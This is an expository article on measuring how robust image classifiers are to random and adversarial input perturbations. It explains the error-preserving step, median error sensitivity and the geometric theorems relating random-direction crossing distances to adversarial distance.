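# Measuring the robustness of image classifiers by how far inputs can move in random directions before errors rise

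## Classification errors, perturbed inputs and two kinds of distance

The robustness of an image classifier is how well its predictions hold up when its input images change slightly. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, use the word for stability under both random changes, such as noise, and adversarial changes, which are designed to cause mistakes. One way to measure robustness is to move a set of test images along random directions and record how far they can go before the classifier makes noticeably more errors. The largest step that keeps the errors within a chosen tolerance is the error-preserving step. Philipp and Carbonell (2018), in *The Nonlinearity Coefficient*, used a measure of this kind as a check in a large study of neural networks. A more familiar approach looks for the smallest change, in any direction,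 that alters a prediction. Both approaches measure distances between images, so we must first define distance.

### Images, classifiers and test error

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, each with three whole numbers from 0 to 255 for the strength of red, green and blue. Listed together, these numbers form a vector, and how many there are is the input dimension, d. CIFAR-10, a standard collection in this field, holds 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*), so each image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Just as two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper and three fix a point in a room, these numbers fix a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions, where the ordinary formulas for length and distance still work. Many authors rescale the pixel values to run from 0 to 1, which divides every distance by 255, so a distance is hard to interpret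 without knowing the scale.

A classifier is a function that takes the d numbers and returns a score for each class. It predicts the class with the highest score. *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*, a Stanford lecture (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of a four-pixel image with values 56, 231, 24 and 2. For each class, the classifier multiplies these values by that class's weights, adds up the products and then adds a constant. The cat score is −96.8 and the dog score, the highest, is 437.9, so the prediction is "dog". A classifier that only computes weighted sums is linear. A neural network chains many weighted sums together with simple nonlinear functions in between, so its scores can vary with the input in much more complicated ways. Training adjusts the weights until the predictions fit a set of labelled examples.

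A classifier may have memorised its training images, so its performance on them is a poor guide to how it will do on new ones. CIFAR-10 therefore sets aside 10,000 images for testing. The test error is the share of these images for which the predicted class differs from the label, so a classifier that gets 600 wrong has a test error of 6%. The base error is the share of inputs the classifier gets wrong before any perturbation, and it is the starting level from which a rise in errors is measured.

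Suppose a picture of a deer turns into a picture of a horse, with each pixel value changing gradually. If the classifier labels both pictures correctly, the predicted class must change somewhere along the way. The points where it changes make up the decision boundary. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, define the boundary between two classes as the set of inputs that receive equal scores for both. With ten classes, such a tie changes the prediction only where the two tied scores are also the highest. A neural network's boundary can bend, but the boundary between two classes of a linear classifier is flat. It is a straight line if inputs have two values, a plane if they have three, and the equivalent of a plane in higher dimensions.

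### Perturbations and their length

A perturbation is a list of d numbers to add to an image, one for each of its values. Its Euclidean length is the ordinary straight-line distance between the old image and the new one, which Pythagoras' theorem gives for any number of dimensions:

length of r = √(r₁² + r₂² + … + r_d²)

Very different changes can have the same length. In a CIFAR-10 image with values scaled from 0 to 1, hardly anyone would notice if 0.01 were added to all 3,072 values. That perturbation has length 0.01 × √3,072, or about 0.55. Adding 0.55 to only one value gives a perturbation of the same length but puts a bright speck in one pixel. Some papers, including *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues, 2016), instead use the maximum-change norm, which is the largest change to any single value. This norm is 0.01 for the faint change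 and 0.55 for the speck.

Neither distance reliably reflects how different two images look to people. The lecture by Li and colleagues includes three altered copies of one photograph, one with parts covered up, one shifted by a pixel and one tinted, all at the same pixel distance from the original. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) also acknowledges that no such distance matches human judgements of similarity perfectly. Euclidean length is still useful because it is easy to compute and many geometric results apply to it, but a classifier that tolerates longer perturbations does not necessarily tolerate more visible ones.

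### The adversarial distance

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, illustrate this with a picture of a panda. The network labels the original "Panda" and mislabels the altered copy, although the two look identical to people.

How small can such a change be? The adversarial distance of an image is the length of the smallest perturbation, in any direction, that changes its predicted class. In symbols, if k(x) is the class the classifier predicts for the image x, then

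adversarial distance of x = the smallest length of r for which k(x + r) ≠ k(x).

This is also the distance from x to the nearest point of the decision boundary. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) uses this definition and divides by the length of the image vector to remove the dependence on pixel scale. The formula uses the predicted class, not the true label, so an image that the classifier already gets wrong also has an adversarial distance, and crossing the boundary might correct the mistake.

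Test error and adversarial distance are separate properties of a classifier. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) shows this with images that contain a single line, vertical in one class and horizontal in the other. Every pixel is also brighter by a small amount a in the vertical-line images and darker by a in the horizontal-line images. Suppose the images are 5 by 5 pixels, with a line of brightness 1 on a background of 0, and a is 0.01. The pixels of a vertical-line image then add up to 5.25 and those of a horizontal-line image to 4.75. A linear classifier that checks whether the sum exceeds 5 makes no errors, even though it ignores the direction of the line. Darkening each pixel of a vertical-line image by slightly more than 0.01 flips the prediction, and the length of that perturbation is only about 0.01 × √25 = 0.05. A classifier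 with high error that no perturbation can affect is easier to produce, because it only has to give every image the same label.

For a linear classifier with two classes, the adversarial distance has an exact formula. It is the perpendicular distance to the flat boundary, which equals the gap between the two classes' scores divided by the length of the difference between their weight vectors. For neural networks, Bastani and colleagues describe the exact search as typically intractable, and practical methods use approximations. The DeepFool algorithm, for instance, treats the network as linear near the current point, steps to where the boundary would be if that were true, and repeats until the predicted class changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that this procedure may miss the smallest perturbation. Any perturbation that changes the predicted class gives an upper limit on the adversarial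 distance, but failing to find a shorter one does not prove that none exists. Published adversarial distances for neural networks are often such upper limits, so a better search algorithm can lower them without any change to the network.

### Random directions and the crossing distance

A direction is a perturbation of length 1, and moving an image a distance t along it means adding t times that perturbation. To pick a direction at random, researchers usually draw d independent numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and divide the resulting vector by its length. The result is an isotropic direction, meaning that every orientation is equally likely. A normal distribution is bell-shaped, with values near the mean the most common and a standard deviation that sets how widely they spread.

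The crossing distance is how far an image must move in a given direction before the predicted class first changes. Each image has only one adversarial distance but has a crossing distance for every direction, none of which can be shorter than the adversarial distance. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, search both ways along a random line and take the nearer crossing, whereas the crossing distance here is measured one way only.

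Finding a boundary crossing along a ray requires only the classifier's predictions. Paiton and colleagues, who sample random directions inside chosen subspaces of the input space, use a binary search. It starts from two points on the ray with different predicted classes, tests the point halfway between them, keeps the half whose endpoints have different predicted classes, and repeats. If the ray crosses the boundary several times, this kind of search can find a later crossing and overstate the distance. Some rays also reach the limits on pixel values before they reach the boundary, and points beyond those limits are not valid images.

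Other studies add noise without fixing its length in advance. Levene and Harris, for example, add separately drawn normal noise with mean 0 and a set variance to each numeric input. The two approaches are similar when d is large, because independent noise with standard deviation σ in every value then nearly always has a length close to σ√d. Noise with σ = 0.01 on a CIFAR-10 image is therefore roughly a step of 0.55 in an isotropic direction.

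Isotropic directions do not reflect what images look like. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be bright or dark together, whereas isotropic noise changes each pixel independently and looks like static. The covariance of a dataset is a d by d table that records how strongly each pair of input values varies together, with the variance of each value on the diagonal. Random draws that follow this table vary most where the data vary most, and each gives a covariance-shaped direction. Philipp and Carbonell base their nonlinearity coefficient on such draws. It describes how sensitive a network's output is to small random changes in its input.

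### A point near a straight boundary

A two-dimensional example shows how these distances relate. Suppose a point lies 1 cm from a straight line that serves as the decision boundary. The shortest path to the line is the perpendicular, so the adversarial distance is 1 cm. Among rays drawn from the point in random directions, one at 60 degrees to the perpendicular crosses the line after 2 cm, and one at 80 degrees crosses after nearly 6 cm. A ray at 90 degrees runs parallel to the line and never reaches it. Half of the possible directions point away from the line, and rays in those directions never cross it either, so their crossing distance is infinite.

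A single infinite value makes an average infinite, which is one reason to describe crossing distances by their median and percentiles instead. Half of the measurements fall below the median, and 90% fall below the 90th percentile. Among the rays in the drawing that cross, the median crossing distance is about 1.4 cm and the 90th percentile is about 6.4 cm.

One can also fix the distance first and then count the crossings. On a circle of radius 2 cm around the point, one third of the circumference lies beyond the line. On a circle of radius 1.05 cm, about a tenth does. In their 2015 paper, Fawzi and colleagues define robustness to random noise in this way, as the largest radius at which the share of random points with a changed prediction stays within a chosen limit. The error-preserving step is similar, but it counts errors across a whole set of images rather than changed predictions around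 a single image. The figures from the drawing do not apply to real images, because directions in a space of 3,072 dimensions are distributed very differently from directions on a sheet of paper.

The boundary need not be straight. Suppose that, instead of the line, a thin spike of the other class comes within 1 cm of the point, and the rest of the boundary is far away. The adversarial distance is still 1 cm, but hardly any random rays will hit the spike, so most crossing distances will be long. The spike is much better than the line for someone worried about a noisy camera, but little better for someone worried about an attacker with full knowledge of the classifier. Actual networks tend to withstand random noise better than adversarial perturbations, so how robust a network appears depends on which distance is measured.

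## How the largest error-preserving step is defined and computed

To find the error-preserving step, one moves a whole batch of images together, each in its own random direction. Philipp and Carbonell called the result the maximal error-preserving perturbation. Their procedure had to work on randomly generated networks with very different sensitivities, which explains some of its odder features, such as a first step of a billionth of a unit.

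### The 2018 procedure

For one batch, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Draw 250 test images at random without repeats, classify them and record the base error.
2. Draw one direction for each image from a normal distribution with mean zero and the same covariance as the data. Keep each direction at the length it happens to have.
3. Set the scale c to 10⁻⁹.
4. Add c times its direction to each original image and classify the results. Mark every image that the network gets wrong, and never remove a mark.
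5. Compute the path error, which is the share of images that have a mark or were wrong at the start. If it is at most 5% higher than the base error, multiply c by 10^(1/10), or about 1.26, and go back to step 4.
6. Otherwise stop. The last value of c that passed is the result for this batch and these directions.

Philipp and Carbonell combined each of 10 batches with each of 10 sets of directions and reported the median of the 100 results. The results cover 25,000 pairs of an image and a direction, but at most 2,500 different images. They are not independent, because each batch and each set of directions is used in ten of them.

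The search is adapted from another measurement in the same paper, which finds how far the inputs can move before a linear approximation of the network becomes inaccurate by more than a factor of two. Both searches use the same starting scale and growth factor. The other measurement has to compare the linear approximation with the network's actual output along some direction in output space, so it also needs random output directions and produces 1,000 values per network. Counting errors requires only the predicted classes and the labels.

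The phrase "5% higher" could mean 5 percentage points higher or higher by 5% of the base error. If the network gets 100 of the 250 images wrong at the start, the first reading allows 12 more errors and the second allows only 5. Both readings fit the only reason Philipp and Carbonell give for choosing 5%, which is that networks with a test error of around 90%, the error rate of guessing among ten classes, should still have a finite result.

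### Path error and endpoint error

Let xᵢ be the i-th image in a batch of B images and uᵢ its direction. The two ways of counting errors are then

endpoint error at c = (number of images for which xᵢ + c·uᵢ is misclassified) / B

path error at c = (number of images for which xᵢ + s·uᵢ is misclassified for at least one s from 0 to c) / B

Path error and endpoint error both equal the base error at c = 0. As c grows, the path gets longer, and an image misclassified at any point on it remains counted as an error, so path error never falls. The scales at which path error stays within the tolerance therefore form a single interval starting at zero, and the largest error-preserving step is the upper end of that interval. Endpoint error can fall as c grows, because a ray may leave the region where the prediction is correct and later re-enter it.

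In an example batch of ten images, the classifier gets one wrong at the start, so the base error is 10%. Five more are first misclassified at c = 0.3, 0.5, 0.9, 1.4 and 2.0, and the other four never are. With a tolerance of 20 percentage points, up to three images may be wrong. The fourth error comes at 0.9, so the error-preserving step is just under 0.9. The search reports 0.79 because the next value it tests, 1.00, gives four errors.

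Now suppose that the image that went wrong at 0.5 is right again from 0.8 onwards. The errors at the scales that the search tests are then:

| Scale c | Path error | Endpoint error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.32 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.40 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.50 | 30% | 30% |
| 0.63 | 30% | 30% |
| 0.79 | 30% | 30% |
| 1.00 | 40% | 30% |
| 1.26 | 40% | 30% |
| 1.58 | 50% | 40% |

The result for path error is the same as before. Endpoint error stays within the tolerance until just under 1.4, and a search based on it would return 1.26. The step based on endpoint error is never shorter than the one based on path error, because every image misclassified at the endpoint is also misclassified somewhere on the path.

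Endpoint error can also make "largest step" ambiguous. In the original batch, if the image that fails at 0.9 recovered at 1.2, the endpoint error would be 40% from 0.9 to 1.2, return to 30%, and reach 40% again at 1.4. A search that stops at the first violation would give just under 0.9, while one that looks for the last acceptable scale would give just under 1.4.

The two counts also treat initially misclassified images differently. In the endpoint error, a perturbation that happens to correct one of these images cancels out a new mistake elsewhere. If a network is right on 10% of images by luck and its predictions change haphazardly as the images move, its endpoint error will stay around 90% at every scale. Its path error will climb towards 100%, because each image it first got right will eventually be misclassified. The finite results that Philipp and Carbonell wanted for such networks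 therefore depend on using path error as well as the small tolerance. Even then, a network that gives every image the same label has an infinite step.

When an image starts out correctly classified, the first change in its predicted class is also its first error. The rise in path error at scale c is therefore the share of the batch that started out correct and has crossed the decision boundary by that scale. If the tolerance allows k additional errors, the error-preserving step ends at the (k + 1)-th shortest crossing distance among the images that started out correct, measured in units of c. In the example, k is 2 and the third shortest crossing is at 0.9. With 250 images and a tolerance of 5 percentage points, k is 12, so the step ends at the thirteenth shortest crossing.

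The step therefore reflects the more fragile images in a batch. In the example, moving the crossings at 1.4 and 2.0 out to 100 would not change the step.

In 2016, Fawzi and colleagues used the distance along a random line, which depends on the first crossing, as path error does. The 2015 noise radius of Fawzi and colleagues resembles endpoint error because it ignores what happens on the way to the perturbed points. They average this radius over images, so very robust images affect the average, but these images don't affect the error-preserving step once they are past the cut-off.

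### What the grid of scales can miss

The tested scales form a geometric series with ten values for every factor of ten. A true step just below 1.00 is reported as 0.79, so the reported value can be up to 21% too low. This rounding hardly matters for networks whose steps differ by factors of thousands, but it can hide differences between classifiers of similar quality, because steps of 0.80 and 0.99 are both reported as 0.79. Taking the median over 100 combinations reduces the effect of random variation but does not remove the rounding.

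The grid can also make the reported step too long. Path error is defined over every point on the segment, but the search classifies images only at the tested scales. Suppose an image is misclassified only between scales 0.85 and 0.95. The search tests 0.79 and then 1.00, so it never marks the image. The computed path error can therefore be lower than the true one, which can allow a longer step. The gaps between tested points grow in proportion to c, so the search is most likely to skip a thin region of errors at the largest scales.

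A finer grid reduces both problems. With a factor of 1.05 instead of 1.26, the rounding down would be at most about 5%, but the search would need nearly five times as many scales to cover the same range. Keeping the coarse grid and adding points only between the last scale that passed and the first that failed takes less computation. This makes the reported value more precise, but the search can still miss thin regions of errors at smaller scales.

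### What one unit of c means

The scale c has no units. Each direction comes from a distribution with the same covariance as the data, so at c = 1 the perturbation is about as large as the difference between a typical input and the average input. Multiplying all pixel values by 255 also makes the directions 255 times longer, so c stays the same.

To convert c into a Euclidean length, one needs the total variance of the data, which is the sum of the variances of all the input values. The average squared length of a direction equals this total, so

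typical length of the perturbation ≈ c × √(total variance)

Before feeding CIFAR-10 images to their networks, Philipp and Carbonell normalised each image, subtracted the average of each input value, and reduced the 3,072 values to 810 with a random projection. They chose 810 because that was enough to hold 99% of the variance. They then rescaled the whole dataset so that the average squared value was 1. The total variance is therefore about 810, and c = 1 corresponds to a length of about √810, or 28. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that they reduced to 334 values in the same way, c = 1 corresponds to a length of about 18.

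These lengths cannot be compared with lengths measured on pixels from 0 to 1. The projection discards information, so many different images produce the same 810 values, and a perturbed input does not correspond to any single image.

For scale, two randomly chosen inputs are typically √2 times the standard length apart, or about 1.4 units. Philipp later reported that the closest test input to a training input is on average 65% as far from it as a random noise vector with the covariance of the data. Such a vector is also about 1.4 units away, so the closest test input is roughly 0.9 units away. An error-preserving step near 1 therefore moves an input about the distance to its nearest neighbour in another part of the dataset, but in a random direction.

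### Median error sensitivity

Philipp (2021), in *The Nonlinearity Coefficient A Practical Guide to Neural Architecture Design*, turned the procedure into a formal definition and inverted the scale. The new quantity, median error sensitivity or MES, is large for fragile networks and small for robust ones. For a batch of inputs x with labels y and random directions δ, let C be the smallest number that is at least 1 and satisfies

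Σ max e(f(x + c·δ), y) ≤ (1 + T) × Σ e(f(x), y), with the maximum over 0 ≤ c < 1/C

Here f is the network, and e is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one. Both sums run over the batch. The maximum on the left is 1 if the input is misclassified anywhere on its path, so the left side is the path error, expressed as a number of inputs. The right side is the number of errors at the start, multiplied by 1 + T, where T is the relative tolerance. MES is the median of C over random batches and directions.

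For a single batch, C is 1 divided by the error-preserving step, unless the step is longer than 1. A step of 0.001 gives C = 1,000, and the ten-image example, with a step of 0.9, gives about 1.11. The range of c excludes 1/C, so a smallest C exists even when an input becomes misclassified at exactly 0.9. Taking the reciprocal reverses the order of the results but leaves the middle one in the middle, so the median C is 1 divided by the median step, apart from a small difference when the median is the average of two middle values. The mean C would not generally equal 1 divided by the mean step.

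Because C cannot go below 1, the definition does not distinguish between steps of c = 1 and larger ones, so networks with steps of 1, 3 and 50 all have an MES of 1. The nonlinearity coefficient, which Philipp compares with MES, also equals 1 for a linear function, so the floor puts the two quantities on similar scales. But it also makes MES unsuitable for ranking very robust classifiers. The 2018 procedure does not cap the step.

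This definition resolves the earlier ambiguity by making the tolerance relative, but the intended value of T is unclear. The formula contains 1 + T, while the caption of the plot comparing MES with the nonlinearity coefficient gives T = 1.05. Taken literally, this allows the number of errors to reach 2.05 times its starting value. A network with a base error above about 49% could then never exceed the tolerance, because 2.05 times its base error is more than 100%. The intended factor is probably 1.05 in total, which matches the 5% in the 2018 paper. Philipp's related measure of linear approximation uses its tolerance directly as a factor, without adding 1, so the two conventions may have been mixed up.

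The ten-image example, which starts with one error, shows the difference. A factor of 1.05 allows no additional errors, so the step ends at 0.3 and C is 3.3. A factor of 2.05 allows one more error, so the step ends at 0.5 and C is 2. Anyone reproducing the measure should state the largest permitted error count, not just T.

Philipp also changed how the directions are drawn. In 2018, each direction was drawn from a normal distribution with the covariance of the data. The 2021 version starts with a vector of fixed length √d in a uniformly random direction, then multiplies it by the square root of the covariance matrix. A normal draw is equivalent to the resulting vector multiplied by a random factor close to 1. That factor has a standard deviation of about 1/√(2d). For d = 810 input values, this is 2.5%, which is far smaller than the grid spacing. For 40 input values, it is about 11%.

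In the same work, Philipp also defines noise-corrupted error, which is the error after blending each input x with a noise vector u as (1 − w)x + wu, for a chosen weight w. This blend equals (1 − w)(x + cu), where c = w/(1 − w), so it shrinks the noisy input x + cu by a factor of 1 − w. A weight of 0.1 corresponds to c ≈ 0.11, and a weight of 0.5 to c = 1. Noise-corrupted error gives the error at a fixed amount of noise, whereas MES gives the amount of noise at which the error first exceeds a fixed limit.

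### Rounding error and computing cost

Computers store numbers with limited precision. Philipp gives the relative spacing between neighbouring numbers as about 10⁻⁷ in the 32-bit format and 10⁻¹⁶ in the 64-bit format. At c = 10⁻⁹, an input value near 1 typically changes in its ninth decimal place. 32-bit arithmetic rounds this change away, so the network receives the original input again and looks robust no matter how sensitive it is. 64-bit arithmetic keeps about seven digits of the change.

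Philipp describes the choice of the first scale as a dilemma. If it is too large, a highly sensitive network fails the first test, which shows only that its step is shorter than that scale. If it is too small, rounding errors at any stage inside the network can corrupt the result. With 64-bit precision, Philipp could compute sensitivities up to 10⁹, and the plot of MES omits all networks above that limit, which are the most fragile ones. In a statistical comparison, it would be better to record their steps as below 10⁻⁹ than to drop them.

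The search requires many forward passes, which run inputs through the network to get its scores, but no other computation on the network. Going from 10⁻⁹ to 1 takes 90 multiplications. If the search succeeds at c = 1 and fails at the next scale, one combination of batch and directions takes 93 forward passes of 250 images each, including the one for the base error. All 100 combinations take about 2.3 million image evaluations, equivalent to classifying the whole CIFAR-10 test set 230 times. Fragile networks need fewer evaluations because their searches end sooner. The 2018 method for the nonlinearity coefficient needs around 105,000 forward passes on CIFAR-10, plus 25,000 backward passes to compute gradients.

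A binary search would save nothing, even though path error never falls, because computing the path error at a large scale requires testing the points before it. A search that classified each image only at the scale being tested would measure endpoint error instead. Two other shortcuts are safer. For an ordinary trained classifier, one could start at 10⁻³, avoiding 60 of the 90 multiplications, and go back to smaller scales only if the first test fails. One could also stop classifying images that already have a mark, provided the network processes each image separately. When the base error is 90%, this leaves only 25 of the 250 images to test after the first pass.

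### Networks with batch normalization

Some networks use batch normalization, which rescales the values inside the network by subtracting their mean over the current batch and dividing by their standard deviation. As the textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) points out, moving an image from one batch to another then changes its prediction. A correct prediction can therefore become wrong even though the image's pixels have not changed.

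The usual remedy is to freeze the means and standard deviations after training. *Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015), which introduced the operation, replaces the batch statistics with statistics for the whole population of inputs, so that each output depends only on its own input. Practitioners can compute these statistics in an additional pass over the training set, but they more commonly keep a running average during training.

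Philipp and Carbonell left the batch statistics active and evaluated all 250 inputs together. This affects much of their evidence, because 39.8% of the architectures in their study used batch normalization. Philipp kept this approach in 2021 so that the measurements would reflect how networks behave during training. Formally, the network becomes a function that takes a whole batch and returns a batch of outputs, and the definition of MES applies almost unchanged.

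Path error still cannot fall under this approach, because the marks remain permanent. However, each image's prediction now also depends on the other 249 images, because they move at every scale too and shift the means and standard deviations used to compute it. The result can therefore no longer be read as a ranking of separate crossing distances, and the batch size becomes part of the definition.

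The effect can be substantial at large scales. Suppose a network's first operation is a weighted sum followed by batch normalization. Independent noise with the covariance of the data multiplies the variance of that sum by 1 + c². At c = 1 the variance doubles, and active batch normalization scales the values back down by a factor of about 1.4. With frozen statistics, the later layers receive values about 1.4 times as spread out as in training. The same trained network can therefore have two different error-preserving steps. Frozen statistics are the right choice for a classifier in ordinary use, where a prediction should not depend on the other images in the batch. A comparison with the 2018 results requires active statistics and batches of 250.

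## What geometry says about random and adversarial distances

If the decision boundary near an image is flat, the adversarial distance and the input dimension determine how often a random step of a given length crosses it. Real boundaries curve, and several theorems bound how curved they can be for this relation to hold. These results apply to individual images, whereas the error-preserving step is measured over many images with different adversarial distances.

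### A flat boundary

Suppose an image lies at distance r from a flat boundary between two classes. Let q be the component of a random unit direction that points straight at the boundary. A step of length t in that direction brings the image t × q closer to the boundary, so it crosses when t = r/q. If q is zero or negative, it never crosses.

An isotropic direction is a vector of d standard normal numbers divided by its length, which is close to √d. Because every orientation is equally likely, we can turn the coordinate axes until the first one is perpendicular to the boundary, and the distribution stays the same. Then q is just the first number divided by the length, or about Z/√d, where Z is standard normal. This gives

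crossing distance ≈ r√d / Z if Z is positive, and infinite otherwise

chance of having crossed by length t ≈ 1 − Φ(r√d / t)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal number is at most z.

For a CIFAR-10 image, d is 3,072 and √d is 55.4. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and an adversarial distance of 0.2, r√d is 11.1, and the formula gives these lengths:

| Share of directions that have crossed | Length of step | Multiple of the adversarial distance | Typical change per pixel value |
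|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.6 | 18 | 0.06 |
| 1% | 4.8 | 24 | 0.09 |
| 5% | 6.7 | 34 | 0.12 |
| 25% | 16.4 | 82 | 0.30 |
| 40% | 43.8 | 219 | 0.79 |
| 50% | infinite | infinite | infinite |

The last two rows have little practical meaning, because changes that large push most pixel values outside their valid range.

In the two-dimensional drawing, a third of the circle with twice the adversarial distance as its radius lay beyond the line. In 3,072 dimensions, the corresponding share of the sphere is below 10⁻¹⁹⁰. This is because about 95% of directions are within two degrees of parallel to any given flat boundary, so an image moving in a random direction usually has to travel a long way to get slightly closer to the boundary.

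The factor √d depends on measuring noise by its Euclidean length. Independent noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel value also has standard deviation σ in the direction of the boundary, whatever d is. For 5% of the perturbed copies to cross the boundary, σ must be r/1.645, which is 0.12 here. This value doesn't change with d, but the noise's total length, σ√d, does. An adversary can put the whole perturbation into the direction of the boundary. A perturbation of length 0.2, spread evenly over the image, changes each value by only 0.0036.

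With more than two classes, a linear classifier has a separate flat boundary for each competing class. If there are nine competing classes and the nearest boundary is 0.2 away, 5% of directions cross that boundary by length 6.7. The share that cross any boundary by that length is therefore at least 5% and at most nine times that, or 45%. With several boundaries, more than half of all directions can eventually cross one.

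### Why the mean crossing distance is useless

The mean crossing distance is infinite because some rays never cross. It is still infinite when those rays are left out, because Z can be arbitrarily close to zero among the rest, and the share of rays with a crossing distance above t shrinks only in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow for a finite mean. In practice, the average of a sample keeps drifting upwards as the sample grows. Half of the rays that cross do so within 16.4, but among 1,000 such rays the longest crossing distance is typically around 9,000, which alone adds 9 to the average.

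A percentile avoids this problem. The 5th percentile of all crossing distances is r√d/1.645, whether the longest distances are 100, a million or infinite. For flat boundaries, every finite percentile is also proportional to the adversarial distance r, so ranking images by their 5th percentile gives the same order as ranking them by r.

### The √d law for linear classifiers

In 2015, Fawzi and colleagues defined noise robustness as the largest radius at which at most a share ε of random perturbations changes the prediction. This radius is such a percentile. The definition considers the prediction only at the end of each perturbation, but this makes no difference for two classes and a flat boundary, because a ray that crosses the boundary never crosses back.

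Their theorem covers linear classifiers with two classes and any ε below 1/12. It places the noise robustness, averaged over the data, between two multiples of the average adversarial distance:

lower multiple = √d / √(2 ln(2/ε))

upper multiple = √d / √(1 − 12ε)

For ε = 1% and d = 3,072, the lower and upper multiples are 17 and 59, and the normal formula gives 24. A tighter version of the upper multiple, 1/√(1 − (12ε)^(1/d)), gives 38 instead of 59.

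In the proof, a flat boundary cuts a sphere of radius η around the image into two parts, and the part on the far side, a spherical cap, is the set of perturbed points with a changed prediction. The cap's share of the sphere's surface is at most 2·exp(−r²d/2η²). Setting this equal to ε and solving for η gives the lower multiple. For the upper multiple, Fawzi and colleagues use a lower bound on the share, (1 − r²/η²)^d / 12. That bound cannot exceed 1/12, although the true share approaches 1/2 for very large spheres. The restriction on ε therefore comes from the proof, and the normal formula works for any ε below 1/2.

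At ε = 0 the noise robustness equals the adversarial distance, since no point on the sphere may change class. When d is 3,072, allowing just one changed prediction in a billion raises the noise robustness to about nine times the adversarial distance.

Fawzi and colleagues illustrate the theorem with their images of vertical and horizontal lines. They reduce the brightness difference as the images get larger to keep the adversarial distance at 0.1. With 2,500 pixels and ε = 1%, the noise robustness is at least 15 times the adversarial distance, and it grows with the number of pixels.

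The theorem holds exactly for linear classifiers and does not cover neural networks. But it shows that in many dimensions, even a flat decision boundary produces a large gap between random and adversarial robustness.

### The worst perturbation in a random subspace

In 2016, Fawzi and colleagues studied perturbations between fully random and fully adversarial by drawing a random m-dimensional subspace and looking for the smallest perturbation inside it that changes the prediction. The size of that perturbation is the adversarial distance when m equals the input dimension d, and the distance along a single random line when m is 1.

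For a flat boundary, the best choice within the subspace is the direction that points most nearly at the boundary. Take the unit vector perpendicular to the boundary. Its squared length is 1, and on average a random subspace with m of the d dimensions captures a share m/d of it. The captured part has a length of about √(m/d), so the smallest perturbation in the subspace has a length of about

r × √(d/m).

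When the dimension m of the random subspace is 1% of the input dimension d, the distance to an error within that subspace is only ten times the adversarial distance, which may still be invisible in a photograph. An almost entirely random perturbation can therefore be dangerous if an adversary controls a small part of it. In one demonstration, the subspace consisted of combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at various positions and sizes, and had a dimension of about d/228. A perturbation built from these words changed a network's prediction without visibly changing the image. The words do not form a random subspace, so the theorem does not strictly cover this case.

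The theorem for linear classifiers places the length between √ζ₁ and √ζ₂ times r√(d/m), where

ζ₁ = 1 / (1 + 2√(ln(1/δ)/m) + 2 ln(1/δ)/m)

ζ₂ = 1 / max(δ^(2/m)/e, 1 − √(2(1 − δ^(2/m))))

and δ sets the permitted chance of failure. With two classes, the range holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ. For δ = 0.05, r = 0.2 and d = 3,072, this gives:

| Subspace dimension m | r√(d/m) | Range with at least 90% probability |
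|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.1 | 3.4 to 366 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 2.1 to 7.8 |
| 30 | 2.0 | 1.5 to 3.2 |
| 300 | 0.64 | 0.58 to 0.72 |

For a single line, the upper end of the range is more than a hundred times the lower end. Most of this spread is unavoidable. In a 300-dimensional subspace, the captured length is a sum over many coordinates, so it hardly varies between draws. A line has only one coordinate, Z, and the crossing distance is r√d divided by |Z|. The normal formula puts the middle 90% of these distances between 5.7 and 177, so the theorem's range is too wide by only a factor of about two at each end. The √d law therefore gives the scale of distances in random directions, but the distance along an individual ray can differ from it by a factor of ten or more.

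With a flat boundary, the two-way search that Fawzi and colleagues use always finds a crossing. The share of crossings at each length is twice the share in the one-way table above, and the median crossing distance is 16.4.

The general theorem for L classes has a weaker guarantee, with probability 1 − 2(L + 1)δ. For ten classes this is 1 − 22δ, which is negative at δ = 0.05 and so guarantees nothing. A useful guarantee needs a smaller δ, which widens the range for m = 1 even further.

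### How curvature breaks the law

A random ray runs almost parallel to the boundary for a long way, so even a gentle bend can change the result. For example, two boundaries might each be a sphere of radius 100 that comes within 0.2 of an image. Either would look almost flat up close, since no two CIFAR-10 images can be more than 55.4 apart.

In the first sketch, the image is inside the sphere, 0.2 from the boundary, and the other class is outside. The boundary bends towards the image on all sides. A ray from the image parallel to the nearest part of the boundary would never cross a flat boundary, but here it hits the sphere at a distance of 6.3. In the second sketch, the other class fills the sphere and the image is just outside. The boundary now bends away from the image, and most rays that would have reached a flat boundary miss the sphere.

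| Boundary | 5% have crossed by | 25% have crossed by | Share that ever cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere around the image | 4.0 | 5.2 | 100% |
| Flat | 6.7 | 16.4 | 50% |
| Sphere filled by the other class | never | never | 0.02% |

The adversarial distance is 0.2 in all three cases. A sphere of radius R curves away from its tangent plane by about t²/(2R) over a sideways distance t. For t = 6.7 and R = 100, that is about 0.22, which is more than the adversarial distance.

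Fawzi and colleagues' 2016 theorem for curved boundaries rules out such cases with a limit on curvature. At each point of the boundary, they find the largest ball that touches it there and lies entirely on one side, and they do this for both sides. The smallest radius found anywhere on the boundary is the worst case, and the curvature κ is 1 divided by this radius. A flat boundary has κ = 0 and a sphere of radius R has κ = 1/R. The condition is

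κ × r ≤ (0.2 / ζ₂) × (m/d).

If the condition holds, the range for flat boundaries widens only slightly, with its lower end multiplied by 0.875 and its upper end by 1.45. For two classes, this wider range holds with probability at least 1 − 4δ.

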